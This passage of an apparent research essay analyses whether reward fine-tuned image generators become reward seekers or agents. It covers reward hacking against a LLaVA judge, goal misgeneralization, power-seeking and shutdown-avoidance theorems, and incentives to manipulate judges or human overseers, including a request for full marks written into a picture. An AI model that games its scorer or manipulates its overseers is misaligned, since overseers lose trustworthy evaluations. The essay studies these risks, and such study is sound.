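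*Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models* also reports that a model trained on the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward or PickScore usually scored higher on all three and on HPSv2. Much of what the model learned must therefore raise all four scores. A model that had learned a generally pleasing style would show this result, but so would one that pursued any one of the rewards, because the scorers tend to agree.

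### The drift toward cartoons

The drift toward cartoons in Black and colleagues' run with LLaVA is a useful test case, because no one had asked for it.

If training has taught the generator a general style, cartoons should also appear for prompts such as "a dog on a beach", where they have no advantage. If it has improved the skill of drawing animals in human activities, the cartoons are a side effect of the material that skill relies on and should appear mostly for prompts of that kind. If the generator pursues reward, it should produce a cartoon or a photograph depending on which LLaVA describes more accurately for that prompt.

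Trainers could also repeat the run with a judge that recognizes photographs and cartoons equally well. If the drift disappeared, it probably arose because LLaVA recognizes cartoons more easily. That still wouldn't show that the network represented anything about LLaVA, because selection alone could produce the drift, as with the captions above the turtles.

The drift toward cartoons shows that reward training can reinforce a feature that merely accompanied success. If cartoons and good matches between image and prompt went together during training, updates that strengthened one would also have strengthened the other.

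### Does training produce reward seekers?

Researchers have long debated whether training makes a system pursue its own reward, mostly in the context of agents and language models. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that it usually doesn't. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button instead of picking up trash.

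Turner limits his claim to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to high reward without learning a model of the environment. DDPO and Flow-GRPO belong to this class. Turner argues that reward in these methods is a tool for changing the network. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot never computed anything about reward, the update has no such computation to strengthen.

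Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't specifically favor systems that aim at reward, because it also favors everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

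Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagrees in the comments. He expects that once a system understands its situation well, a policy that chooses actions for their expected reward will earn more reward than one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. The two policies earn the same only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

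Image rewards certainly don't meet that condition. A misspelled "six" above eight turtles earned a higher reward than the eight turtles would have without it. But a generator can exploit such a gap just by developing a habit of writing captions. Christiano's argument also requires the model to have a sophisticated understanding of the world, and nothing in these experiments suggests that an image generator has learned that a scorer exists.

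Turner has since separated two things that people call reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, a system finds unintended outputs that score well. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by tampering with the scorer. He regards nearly all the reward hacking researchers have observed as specification gaming, which his 2022 argument didn't address. On the available evidence, the turtle captions are specification gaming too. He has also conceded that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen computations that use it. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. A generator that learned from captioned pictures has had much less opportunity to acquire a concept of reward.

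A different reply comes from *meta-learning*, in which training produces a network that itself learns while it runs. Suppose there are two slot machines, and only the left one pays. A simple network with no input, trained by REINFORCE, learns to play the left machine. If we freeze its weights and then make only the right machine pay, it will keep playing the left one forever. If we instead train a network with memory by the same method, we can give it the history of its own rewards as input and often switch which machine pays during training. Once its weights are frozen, this network plays the wrong machine a few times, gets nothing, and changes to the other. Both networks were trained by a model-free method, but the second adjusts its behavior to obtain reward, so we can't tell from the training method alone whether a trained system optimizes reward.

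The second network can do this because it receives its rewards as input. A frozen image generator receives only the prompt, the step number and the half-finished picture. It gets no reward and keeps no record of earlier pictures, so if people started to prefer a different kind of picture, it couldn't discover this by trial and error, and neither could the simple network.

It's still possible that the network estimates at each step how well the half-finished picture will eventually score and steers toward a better result, without ever receiving a reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang showed that such a network can learn to make this estimate. Their critic was a copy of the generator that learned to predict the final reward from half-noisy pictures. But they trained the copy specifically to make that prediction, so their result doesn't show that ordinary reward training produces such an estimate, or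 that a generator would use one.

Turner's definition is also awkward to apply here, because a generator in use never has to choose between a task and a reward. The nearest equivalent is to change which pictures score well. If a new judge gave no credit for writing, a generator that had only learned a habit would still put captions above the turtles, even though they no longer raised the score.

### Competence can hide the wrong goal

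In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe what they call *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not do so as intended. Their paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that this can happen even if the specification is correct.

The best-known example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned just as much reward in training.

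In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had been correct, but the goal was always both yellow and a diagonal line, so success in the original mazes could not show whether color or shape guided the agent.

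Most transfer tests on image models share this weakness. Testing on thirty-eight new animals is like testing on new CoinRun levels with the coin still at the end, because artistic drawings of the new animals still score well. The high scores show that the behavior carries over, but not whether the network learned to make drawings or to satisfy the aesthetic predictor. Only prompts for which drawings don't satisfy the predictor could distinguish the two.

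Goal misgeneralization differs from the reward hacking described in the previous section. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system exploiting a bad reward still scores highly on it, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The turtle captions scored highly on LLaVA's reward, so they fit the description of reward hacking. A generator that made cartoons even for prompts where cartoons lowered that reward would be closer to goal misgeneralization.

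Low scores on new prompts can also result from a lack of ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with *capability misgeneralization*, in which a system becomes incompetent outside its training range. Liu and colleagues' model still failed on 52% of prompts for five or six objects. If those pictures nearly always showed four objects, the model might have learned to stop at four, but if the numbers were scattered around the requested one, it would just be counting imprecisely. Liu and colleagues report only the accuracy, so either is possible.

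More varied training helps. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But rare cases may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to maximize expected reward, even when it comes close to the optimum, can produce goal misgeneralization, while training to minimize the worst expected regret (the shortfall from the best achievable score) cannot. Reward fine-tuning of image generators maximizes an average. Suppose that artistic drawings lower the reward by 0.5 on 1% of the training prompts. Always making drawings then lowers the average reward by only 0.005, which training might not correct, but the worst-case regret is 0.5. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

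Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal-directed behavior. It compares how probable the behavior is under a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward $R$, with how probable it is under a mixture of "devices", which follow fixed policies. An agent is commonly modeled as producing a trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. In a grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed.

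For an image generator, the answer would depend almost entirely on which rewards the mixture includes. Setting $R$ equal to the logarithm of a generator's own probabilities makes the generator look like a perfect agent, much as a suitable reward makes any tuned generator fit the tilted formula. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over rewards is generally hard to define. An agent can also run competently to the wrong place without any internal search, and they state that their experiments don't demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model contains an optimization process of its own.

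### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An image version of the CoinRun test would start with a scorer whose ratings depend on the prompt and that rates drawings above photographs for every training prompt. After training, the experimenters would freeze the generator and choose new prompts for which the same scorer rates photographs higher, although the wording mentions neither. Prompts for passport portraits or car parts might work. Suppose the base model makes photographs for 80% of these prompts. If the tuned model makes far fewer, it has learned a general style. If its share of photographs stays near 80% but it gets the content right more often, it has improved a skill. If the share rises to 95%, although training rewarded only drawings, pursuit of reward becomes a serious possibility.

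A result of 80% would leave some doubt, because a network might pursue reward but represent it badly for passport portraits. The experimenters could also change the reward and describe the new one in the prompt. During training, each prompt would include a scoring rule, such as "brighter pictures score higher" or "fewer colors score higher". They would then freeze the generator and give it a new rule, such as "smaller files score higher". Base models can't reliably follow requests about file size. If the tuned generator removed backgrounds and smoothed surfaces, it would have applied the new rule without any training on file size. A fixed style or a better sense of number couldn't explain that, though a general skill at following instructions might.

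To rule out that last explanation, the experimenters would have to examine the network's internal activity. They could look for a signal that predicts the final reward better than the visible style and content do, then alter it partway through denoising. If the generator uses this signal to guide denoising, setting it falsely low should make the later steps change the picture in ways that would normally raise the score, whereas altering a mere by-product should have no such systematic effect.

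*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closest to part of this experiment. It trains models on the aesthetic predictor, then uses other reward models to score their pictures for unseen animals and for unseen prompts such as "Four wolves in the park". The generator receives no information about the change of scorer, so the results only measure how highly the new scorers rate what it has already learned to produce. Black and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and the other two transfer studies ran neither the full experiment nor the simpler test with photographs. The simpler test would need only a tuned model, its scorer and a few hundred well-chosen prompts.

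## Does describing denoising as a decision process make the generator an agent?

Nobody has run the experiments that would show whether a tuned generator pursues reward, though the language of reinforcement learning may make it seem that it does. Black and colleagues use the field's standard description of a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. They then treat denoising as a sequence of 50 such actions, with a reward only after the last.

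The timing of the reward strengthens the argument. The policy gradient multiplies every step's contribution by the final reward, so training adjusts the first step, when the picture is still pure noise, based on the picture produced 49 steps later. Pursuing a goal usually means acting now for the sake of a later result.

### What the notation leaves open

The single-step and multi-step decision processes that Black and colleagues compare can describe the same generator, with the same sampler, weights and pictures. Describing its denoising as 50 actions instead of one therefore doesn't make it an agent.

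The untuned base model is also a policy in both processes, although no reward influenced it. A program that rolls a die five times is a policy too, if we call each roll an action and the total the reward. A decision process needs states, actions, transitions and a reward, but it can have any policy, including one that the reward doesn't affect.

Unlike a chess player, who has to allow for an opponent's reply, the generator in DDPO's decision process gets no outside response until the scorer rates the finished picture. Each transition only copies the model's own output, so after an early step, only the sampler's random noise and the generator's later steps affect the picture.

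This doesn't rule out agency, because someone doing a jigsaw puzzle alone faces an equally passive world and is still an agent. The argument's claim about early steps needs a closer look.

### The value of a noisy picture

How good is a half-finished picture? One answer is the average reward of the pictures it could still become. With a KL penalty, the right quantity is a slightly different average:

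$$V(x_t) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

The average runs over the pictures the base model would make from $x_t$. $V$ is close to their ordinary average reward when $\beta$ is large, and approaches the best reward still reachable when $\beta$ is small. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates a similar quantity for decision processes in general by working backward from the last action, weighting all actions equally instead of by a base model.

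Applying the tilted formula to the whole route from a given starting noise gives the ideal policy for each step:

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,e^{(V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t))/\beta}$$

A step becomes more probable if it leads to a noisy picture with a higher value.

Suppose the three pictures from before, A, B and C, have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and sampling takes two steps. From some starting noise, the base model goes to half-finished picture H 90% of the time and to K 10% of the time. H always becomes A, while K becomes B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the value of H is 0 and that of K is $\ln(0.9e + 0.1e^2) = 1.16$.

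| Half-finished picture | Leads to | Value | Base model | Ideal tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| K | B or C | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A perfectly trained first step therefore depends on the final reward. But the tuned model doesn't have to calculate 1.16 or compare H with K. It only has to go to K 26% of the time. The evaluation happened during training, when routes through K scored higher on average, so the updates made K more probable. Similarly, a bus driver can follow a timetable that allows extra minutes for morning traffic without predicting the traffic herself, because someone has already measured the delays.

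Changing the later steps would help distinguish planning from the use of a stored result. If an engineer replaced the second step with one that turns K into a worthless blur, a system that worked out K's value from the new step would avoid K, while a stored 26% would not change. Barceló and colleagues made a similar replacement when they started sampling with a tuned face generator and switched to the base model partway. The tuned network couldn't adapt its early steps to the switch, because its inputs carry no information about which model will finish the picture. It could still, in principle, run an internal search based on its usual later steps, so this doesn't rule out planning.

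The value also leaves a trace in the weights that outsiders can measure. If training has reached the tilted distribution at every noise level, then

$$\nabla\log p^*(x_t) = \nabla\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla V(x_t)$$

Each network's noise prediction gives its gradient of log-probability, so subtracting one prediction from the other gives, up to a known factor, the direction in which the value rises. This direction comes from comparing the two networks. The tuned network may never represent future reward as a separate quantity, and the calculation doesn't prove that it does.

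### Does it help to predict the generator as an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined agency without reference to what happens inside a system. As MacDermott and colleagues summarize his view, we are justified in attributing mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. He distinguished it from the *physical stance*, in which we predict a thing's behavior from its physical makeup.

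A generator trained to make small JPEG files has some claim to agency by Dennett's criterion. Someone who knew only that it "wants small files" and how JPEG compression works could have predicted the missing backgrounds and the smooth animals without examining the weights. But "it wants to draw what the prompt describes" is just as useful for predicting the untuned model. Both models therefore meet the criterion in a qualified sense, and neither the reward nor describing denoising as a decision process is the reason.

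Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a comparison of agents with devices, much like Langosco and colleagues' test. They describe a device directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If the two mixtures are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

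Here $M_g$ is the probability that the mixture of agents assigns to the observed outputs, given the inputs, and $M_d$ is the same for the mixture of devices.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The devices chose each move from the previous move and the cell in front, while the agents headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were nearly 300 million times as probable under the mixture of devices as under the mixture of agents. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 times as probable under the mixture of agents. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36 was still classified as an agent. Random moves fitted both descriptions badly, and the test gave a 92% probability that they came from a device.

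Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network resembles a tuned image generator in some ways. It can play well by reacting to the board position, even without AlphaGo's usual search through future moves. They think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, because "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description, whereas a mechanical one would be mostly a long list of weights.

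This reasoning is weaker for image generators. The rules of Go and the goal of winning determine, in principle, which moves are good. From the goal of a small file alone, an observer would predict a blank picture. To predict a smooth fox on a plain background, the observer also needs all the base model's weights, so the goal shortens only the part of the description that covers what fine-tuning changed.

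The three-picture example shows how much the result depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose someone sees 20 pictures from the model tuned at $\beta=0.25$, and 17 are C and 3 are B, which is about what we should expect. The devices are generators with fixed but unknown frequencies, and the agents have one of three goals: to produce A, B or C. Orseau and colleagues' formulas then give a 32% probability that the generator is an agent. An observer who considered only the goal of producing C would get 58%. If all 20 pictures were C, the probability with three goals would be 79%, and it would be the same for a rubber stamp that printed C every time.

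### What happens when the consequences change?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this kind of test. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviors, a mechanical description is already so short that a description in terms of goals is no shorter. Second, a test that considers only what a system actually does can classify an accidental fit as agency, as with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

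"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock in a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The formal version uses a causal graph in which each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines it from its causes. For an image generator, the variables might be the picture and its score. The picture counts as a decision aimed at the score if two conditions hold. First, the rule that produces pictures changes when the scoring rule changes, even if the score has no further effects. Second, this response disappears when pictures no longer affect anything. Otherwise, the system would be reacting to the scoring rule for some reason other than its pictures'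 consequences.

A frozen generator isn't an agent by this test, because swapping the scorer doesn't change its pictures.

The generator together with its training process does pass. Black and colleagues' two file-size runs come close to the required experiment, because they trained the same base model with the same method, reversed the reward, and got the opposite kind of picture. The response would also disappear if every picture received the same score regardless of what it showed, because all the advantages would then be zero, whatever that score was.

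Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, that the training process is an agent but the learned policy usually isn't. They use a thermostat as an analogy. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

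Responding to a prompt is not enough for a frozen generator to meet the definition. If success means matching the prompt, asking for a dog instead of a cat changes both the scoring rule and the picture. But the generator would draw the dog even if its pictures had no effect on any score. It would meet the definition if it adapted to a new reward described in the prompt and stopped adapting when told in the prompt that its picture could not affect the score.

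Ordinary imitation training also meets the definition, which is a less comfortable result. If developers changed the denoising loss so that it was lowest when the network predicted twice the true noise, training would produce a network that did so. By this test, the imitation process is an agent aimed at low prediction error, and reward training is an agent aimed at high scores for finished pictures. The reward changes the aim of an adaptive process that already existed.

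The answer also depends on how someone draws the graph. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the graph omits the true goal, their method instead labels the variables that feed into that goal as goals. In their analysis of training with a critic, a detailed graph contains two agents, an actor that acts on the critic's estimates and a critic that aims to predict the reward accurately. A coarser graph of the same system contains only one agent. The critic-based method of Liang, Zhang and Yang could presumably be drawn either way.

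MacDermott and colleagues add that the definition in *Discovering Agents* doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves toward it. The earlier method finds an agent if the cheese's location is part of a mechanism in the graph, but not if it is an ordinary variable. So the method's answer can still depend on the notation, as it did in the argument from decision processes. The method is still much more informative than that argument, because once the variables are fixed, an experiment can show that a system isn't an agent.

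### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a measure they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It starts from the hypothesis that a system is optimizing some utility function $U$ with some degree of competence, and measures how much better this hypothesis predicts the system's behavior than a uniform guess. For a single choice among $N$ pictures, the predicted distribution is

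$$q_k(x) = \frac{e^{k\,U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{k\,U(x')}}$$

where $k$ represents competence: at 0 the choice is random, and as $k$ grows the best picture becomes certain. (They call this parameter β, but it isn't the KL coefficient.) The score of a generator $p$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(p) = \max_k\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ln q_k(x)\big] + \ln N$$

The score is 0 for a generator that chooses uniformly at random, and it can't exceed $\ln N$. Shifting or rescaling the utility doesn't change it. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

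These are the scores for the three-picture example, with the reward as the utility. In the last column, the score is negative when the average reward is lower than random choice would achieve. MacDermott and colleagues mention this adjustment but don't adopt it.

| Generator | Average reward | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.11 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Tuned, $\beta=1$ | 0.32 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
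| Tuned, $\beta=0.25$ | 1.81 | 0.58 | +0.58 |
| Always picture C | 2.00 | 1.10 | +1.10 |

The base model scores higher on MEG than either tuned model, although the reward played no part in its training. MEG gives full credit for reliably avoiding a high reward, and the base model rarely produces high-scoring pictures. The signed version ranks the generators more sensibly, but under it the base model counts as working against the reward, when it is only copying a collection in which those pictures are rare.

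As with Langosco and colleagues' test, an ordinary sampler always does well if the utility $U$ is the logarithm of its own probabilities, $\ln p(x)$. At $k=1$, the predicted distribution is exactly $p$, and the score is $\ln N$ minus the entropy of $p$, the highest score any utility can give. For the base model this is again 0.74, but it matches the earlier score to two decimals only because the base frequencies happen to fall about tenfold with each point of reward. A high score of this kind means that the generator spreads its probability unevenly over the possible pictures, as any generator must to produce recognizable pictures.

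MacDermott and colleagues warn that, given enough freedom in choosing the utility, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They therefore think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would reveal little. The same applies to an image generator and its pictures.

They recommend measuring goal-directedness toward something beyond the system's own actions, such as the state of the world. For an image generator, this could be the viewer's reaction. A system always scores zero for a variable it can't affect. They also prove that if a system influences a target only through an intermediate variable, its maximum score over all utility functions is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. A generator reaches its viewers only through its pictures, so any directedness toward viewers would also show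 up as directedness toward pictures. But directedness toward pictures doesn't imply directedness toward viewers, and nearly every generator scores high for pictures.

Another possible fix is to compare the generator with its base model instead of with random choice. The predicted distribution becomes $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{k r(x)}$, rescaled to sum to one. The base model then scores 0, as it should, and the models tuned at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ score 0.12 and 3.7, which are their KL divergences from the base model. This version measures how much of the change in the pictures the reward explains. But a filter that discards low-scoring pictures from the base model could get the same score as a tuned network, so even this version measures the result of optimization and not the mechanism that produced it.

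### What each verdict predicts

| Definition | Is the frozen generator an agent? | What the answer helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Yes, to the extent that this is useful, and so is the base model | Features of the pictures under familiar conditions |
| Orseau and colleagues | It depends on which goals and devices the observer considers | Whether a goal or a fixed rule will fit further outputs better |
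| Kenton and colleagues | Generally no, but the training process is | What will happen if the scorer changes |
| MacDermott and colleagues | To a degree, which can be high even without reward training | How well a given utility fits outputs for similar prompts |

The prediction about a changed scorer is the most useful one for safety. If the trainers repaired LLaVA so that it ignored writing, the generator would keep putting captions above the turtles until training resumed. The captions should then become less common, and pictures that happened to exploit another flaw in LLaVA might spread instead.

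We can also make the intentional stance fit the frozen generator's behavior, but only by adding that the generator believes the old LLaVA is still in place and can never find out otherwise. It is simpler to describe it as a generator that writes captions.

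## Does a reward for a single image create incentives to gain influence?

AI safety researchers worry less about a generator that writes captions above turtles than about systems that gather resources, avoid shutdown or manipulate people because doing so would help with some other aim. That reason for acting is called an *instrumental incentive*. Whether one exists depends on the task, not on what happens inside the network, so we can look for it without first deciding whether the generator is an agent.

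### Why different goals might call for the same means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Two of them are protecting itself and acquiring resources. For example, a system built to prove theorems will prove fewer if someone switches it off and more if it gets extra computers.

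Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But his *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for so many purposes. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom is humble about what a superintelligence would want but not about the means it would use.

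Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this argument into mathematics. (The first author is the Alex Turner who argued that reward is not the optimization target.) They consider Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and define the power of a state $s$ as an average over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

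Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward any policy can collect starting from $s$, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, then has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two terminal states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

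In the simplest case of Turner and colleagues' theorem, going left leads to one terminal state and going right leads to a choice of two. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and four of them put the highest reward on the right. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, and no third action leads to the same states, then the action with more options is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the other action.

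Shutdown is often a terminal state in such models. A policy that maximizes long-run average reward tends to avoid it, because shutdown rules out every other outcome. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state, while survival keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem covers optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues stress that trained policies are rarely optimal and that they have not proved superintelligent systems will seek power. "Most" also means most rearrangements of a reward, whereas designers try to choose a good reward. Even the link between power and optimal behavior has exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

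### What power means while a picture forms

DDPO's decision process is finite, since a computer stores each noisy picture with limited precision. But it lacks most of the features that make power useful. The sampler takes a fixed number of steps, so no action can shorten or prolong the episode. The generator can't save money, computing time or information for later, because the next picture starts from new noise. The scorer gives one reward, for the finished picture, and nothing the generator does afterwards can raise it.

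In theory, the sampler's last action could still produce any finished picture, whatever it has drawn so far, so all the states at a given step have the same power.

In practice, each step adds only a little noise, so a nearly finished picture of a cat won't turn into one of a bridge. If we count only the pictures the sampler has a realistic chance of reaching, some states do offer more options than others. In the example from the previous section, half-finished picture H could only become picture A, while K could become B or C. With random rewards, K has power 2/3 and H has power 1/2, as in the fork-in-the-road example.

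So the theorem applies to denoising, but "keeping options open" here means at most leaving the picture undecided for longer. Whatever power K has is gone once the picture is finished. Delaying is also of little use, because the prompt and the reward stay the same and the only new information is the sampler's own noise.

### Which variables could the generator gain by controlling?

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check for incentives one variable at a time. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and mark one variable as the decision and another as the utility.

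In a causal diagram of an image generator, arrows run from the starting noise to a slightly less noisy picture, then to the next, and so on to the finished picture. (Researchers call the intermediate pictures *latents* when the model stores them in compressed form.) The prompt has an arrow to every step. Arrows run to the score from the finished picture, the prompt and the reward model's weights. Everitt and colleagues' results cover a single decision, so we can treat one early denoising step as the decision and assume the later steps follow fixed rules.

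Suppose the decision could influence some variable $X$ while its other effects stayed the same. Would the choice still matter? If so, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some alternative decision $d$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d}\mid o\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid o\big]$$

where $o$ is whatever the decision-maker observes, $U$ is the utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had after $d$ and everything else followed from the actual decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

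| Variable | Can a denoising step affect it? | Can it affect this picture's score? | Possible control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later noisy pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model's weights | No | Yes | No |
| Next user's prompt | Not in training, perhaps in use | No | No |

The reward does create an incentive to reach some noisy pictures rather than others. If the base model takes the last step, going to K earns an average reward of 1.1 and going to H earns 0. This incentive is harmless because it only favors half-finished pictures that tend to become good finished ones.

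Control over the reward model's weights would be very useful, since they could be set to give every picture full marks. Everitt and colleagues call this *value of control* and distinguish it from an incentive, which also requires that the decision can affect the variable. Trainers freeze the reward model during a run, so the choice of picture can't affect the weights and creates no incentive to control them.

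When people use an image generator, a picture can affect the next prompt. For example, a user who likes a picture of a castle might ask for another. But the second prompt can't change the first picture's score, and that picture may not have been scored at all.

The missing paths are good evidence because they don't depend on how capable the network is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that if no path leads from an agent's decision to a variable, the agent can't cause any value of that variable, intentionally or otherwise. The paper also distinguishes incentives, which concern what an optimal policy would gain from control, from intentions, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Finding an incentive in the diagram therefore doesn't show that a trained generator intends anything.

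All of this assumes the diagram is complete. Everitt and colleagues warn that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and that such diagrams cannot easily represent relationships that change over time. For image generators, several likely changes would add arrows to the diagram.

### Pictures that influence their judge

When LLaVA is the judge, one arrow runs from the picture to LLaVA's description and another from the description to the score. This path allows an incentive to control the description, and the captions above the turtles did affect it, although LLaVA's weights never changed. A judge that follows instructions might be even easier to influence, for example with a request for full marks written in the picture.

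When a person gives the rating, the image affects the reward through that person's attention, mood and beliefs. Everitt and colleagues relate this to computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would manipulate its objective or its human overseer to obtain reward. They call this a control incentive on the objective or on the overseer's behavior.

When the reward is for a single image, the image's effect on the judge can raise that reward only if it happens before the rating. Making the judge trust or depend on the generator in the long run therefore adds nothing to the reward. An image could still mislead or upset a judge, which is a reason to be careful with human judges.

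### Rewards that arrive after people have changed

Everitt and colleagues' main example of a control incentive is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the system can earn more reward by changing what people think. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, posts that provoke strong emotions may earn more reward.

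An image generator would be in the same position if its developers tuned it on how much people used the service after seeing a picture. Suppose viewers click on picture P 10% of the time and on picture Q 8% of the time, but Q leaves them a little more excitable, so they click on each of the next ten pictures 11% of the time instead of 10%. If the reward counts only clicks on the first picture, P has the higher expected reward, 0.10 to 0.08. If it counts clicks on all eleven pictures, Q does, 1.18 to 1.10. A policy gradient would then make pictures like Q more common, even if the network represented nothing about its viewers' moods.

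Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions then no longer affects the reward. PickScore already works roughly like this. It was trained on choices people made before the generator's training began, so the generator's new images can't alter those choices.

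The remedy works only if the model predicts what the original user would choose. If it learned from people who had already seen many posts, its predictions would include the influence of those posts. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose training it to predict clicks on posts that users see individually. The Pick-a-Pic data behind PickScore doesn't meet this standard, because its users contributed an average of 133 examples each, so earlier pictures may have affected later choices.

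Developers may also retrain the reward model on ratings of the generator's latest pictures. The generator's pictures can then influence the reward model's weights, because they affect the ratings used to train its next version, which scores later pictures. An update that credits each picture only with its own score still doesn't account for this influence, but other parts of the training process may.

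### Selection across many episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a training process can start to reward such long-term effects without anyone intending it. Auto-induced distributional shift means that a system changes the distribution of its own later inputs. A task can contain an incentive to do this that is *hidden* from the learner, which then behaves as if the incentive weren't there. They wanted to know what would reveal the incentive to the learner.

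In one of their tests, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection gains half a point immediately but loses a full point on the next move. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per move, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with REINFORCE, counting only the immediate reward. Such a learner should defect, and with REINFORCE alone it almost always did.

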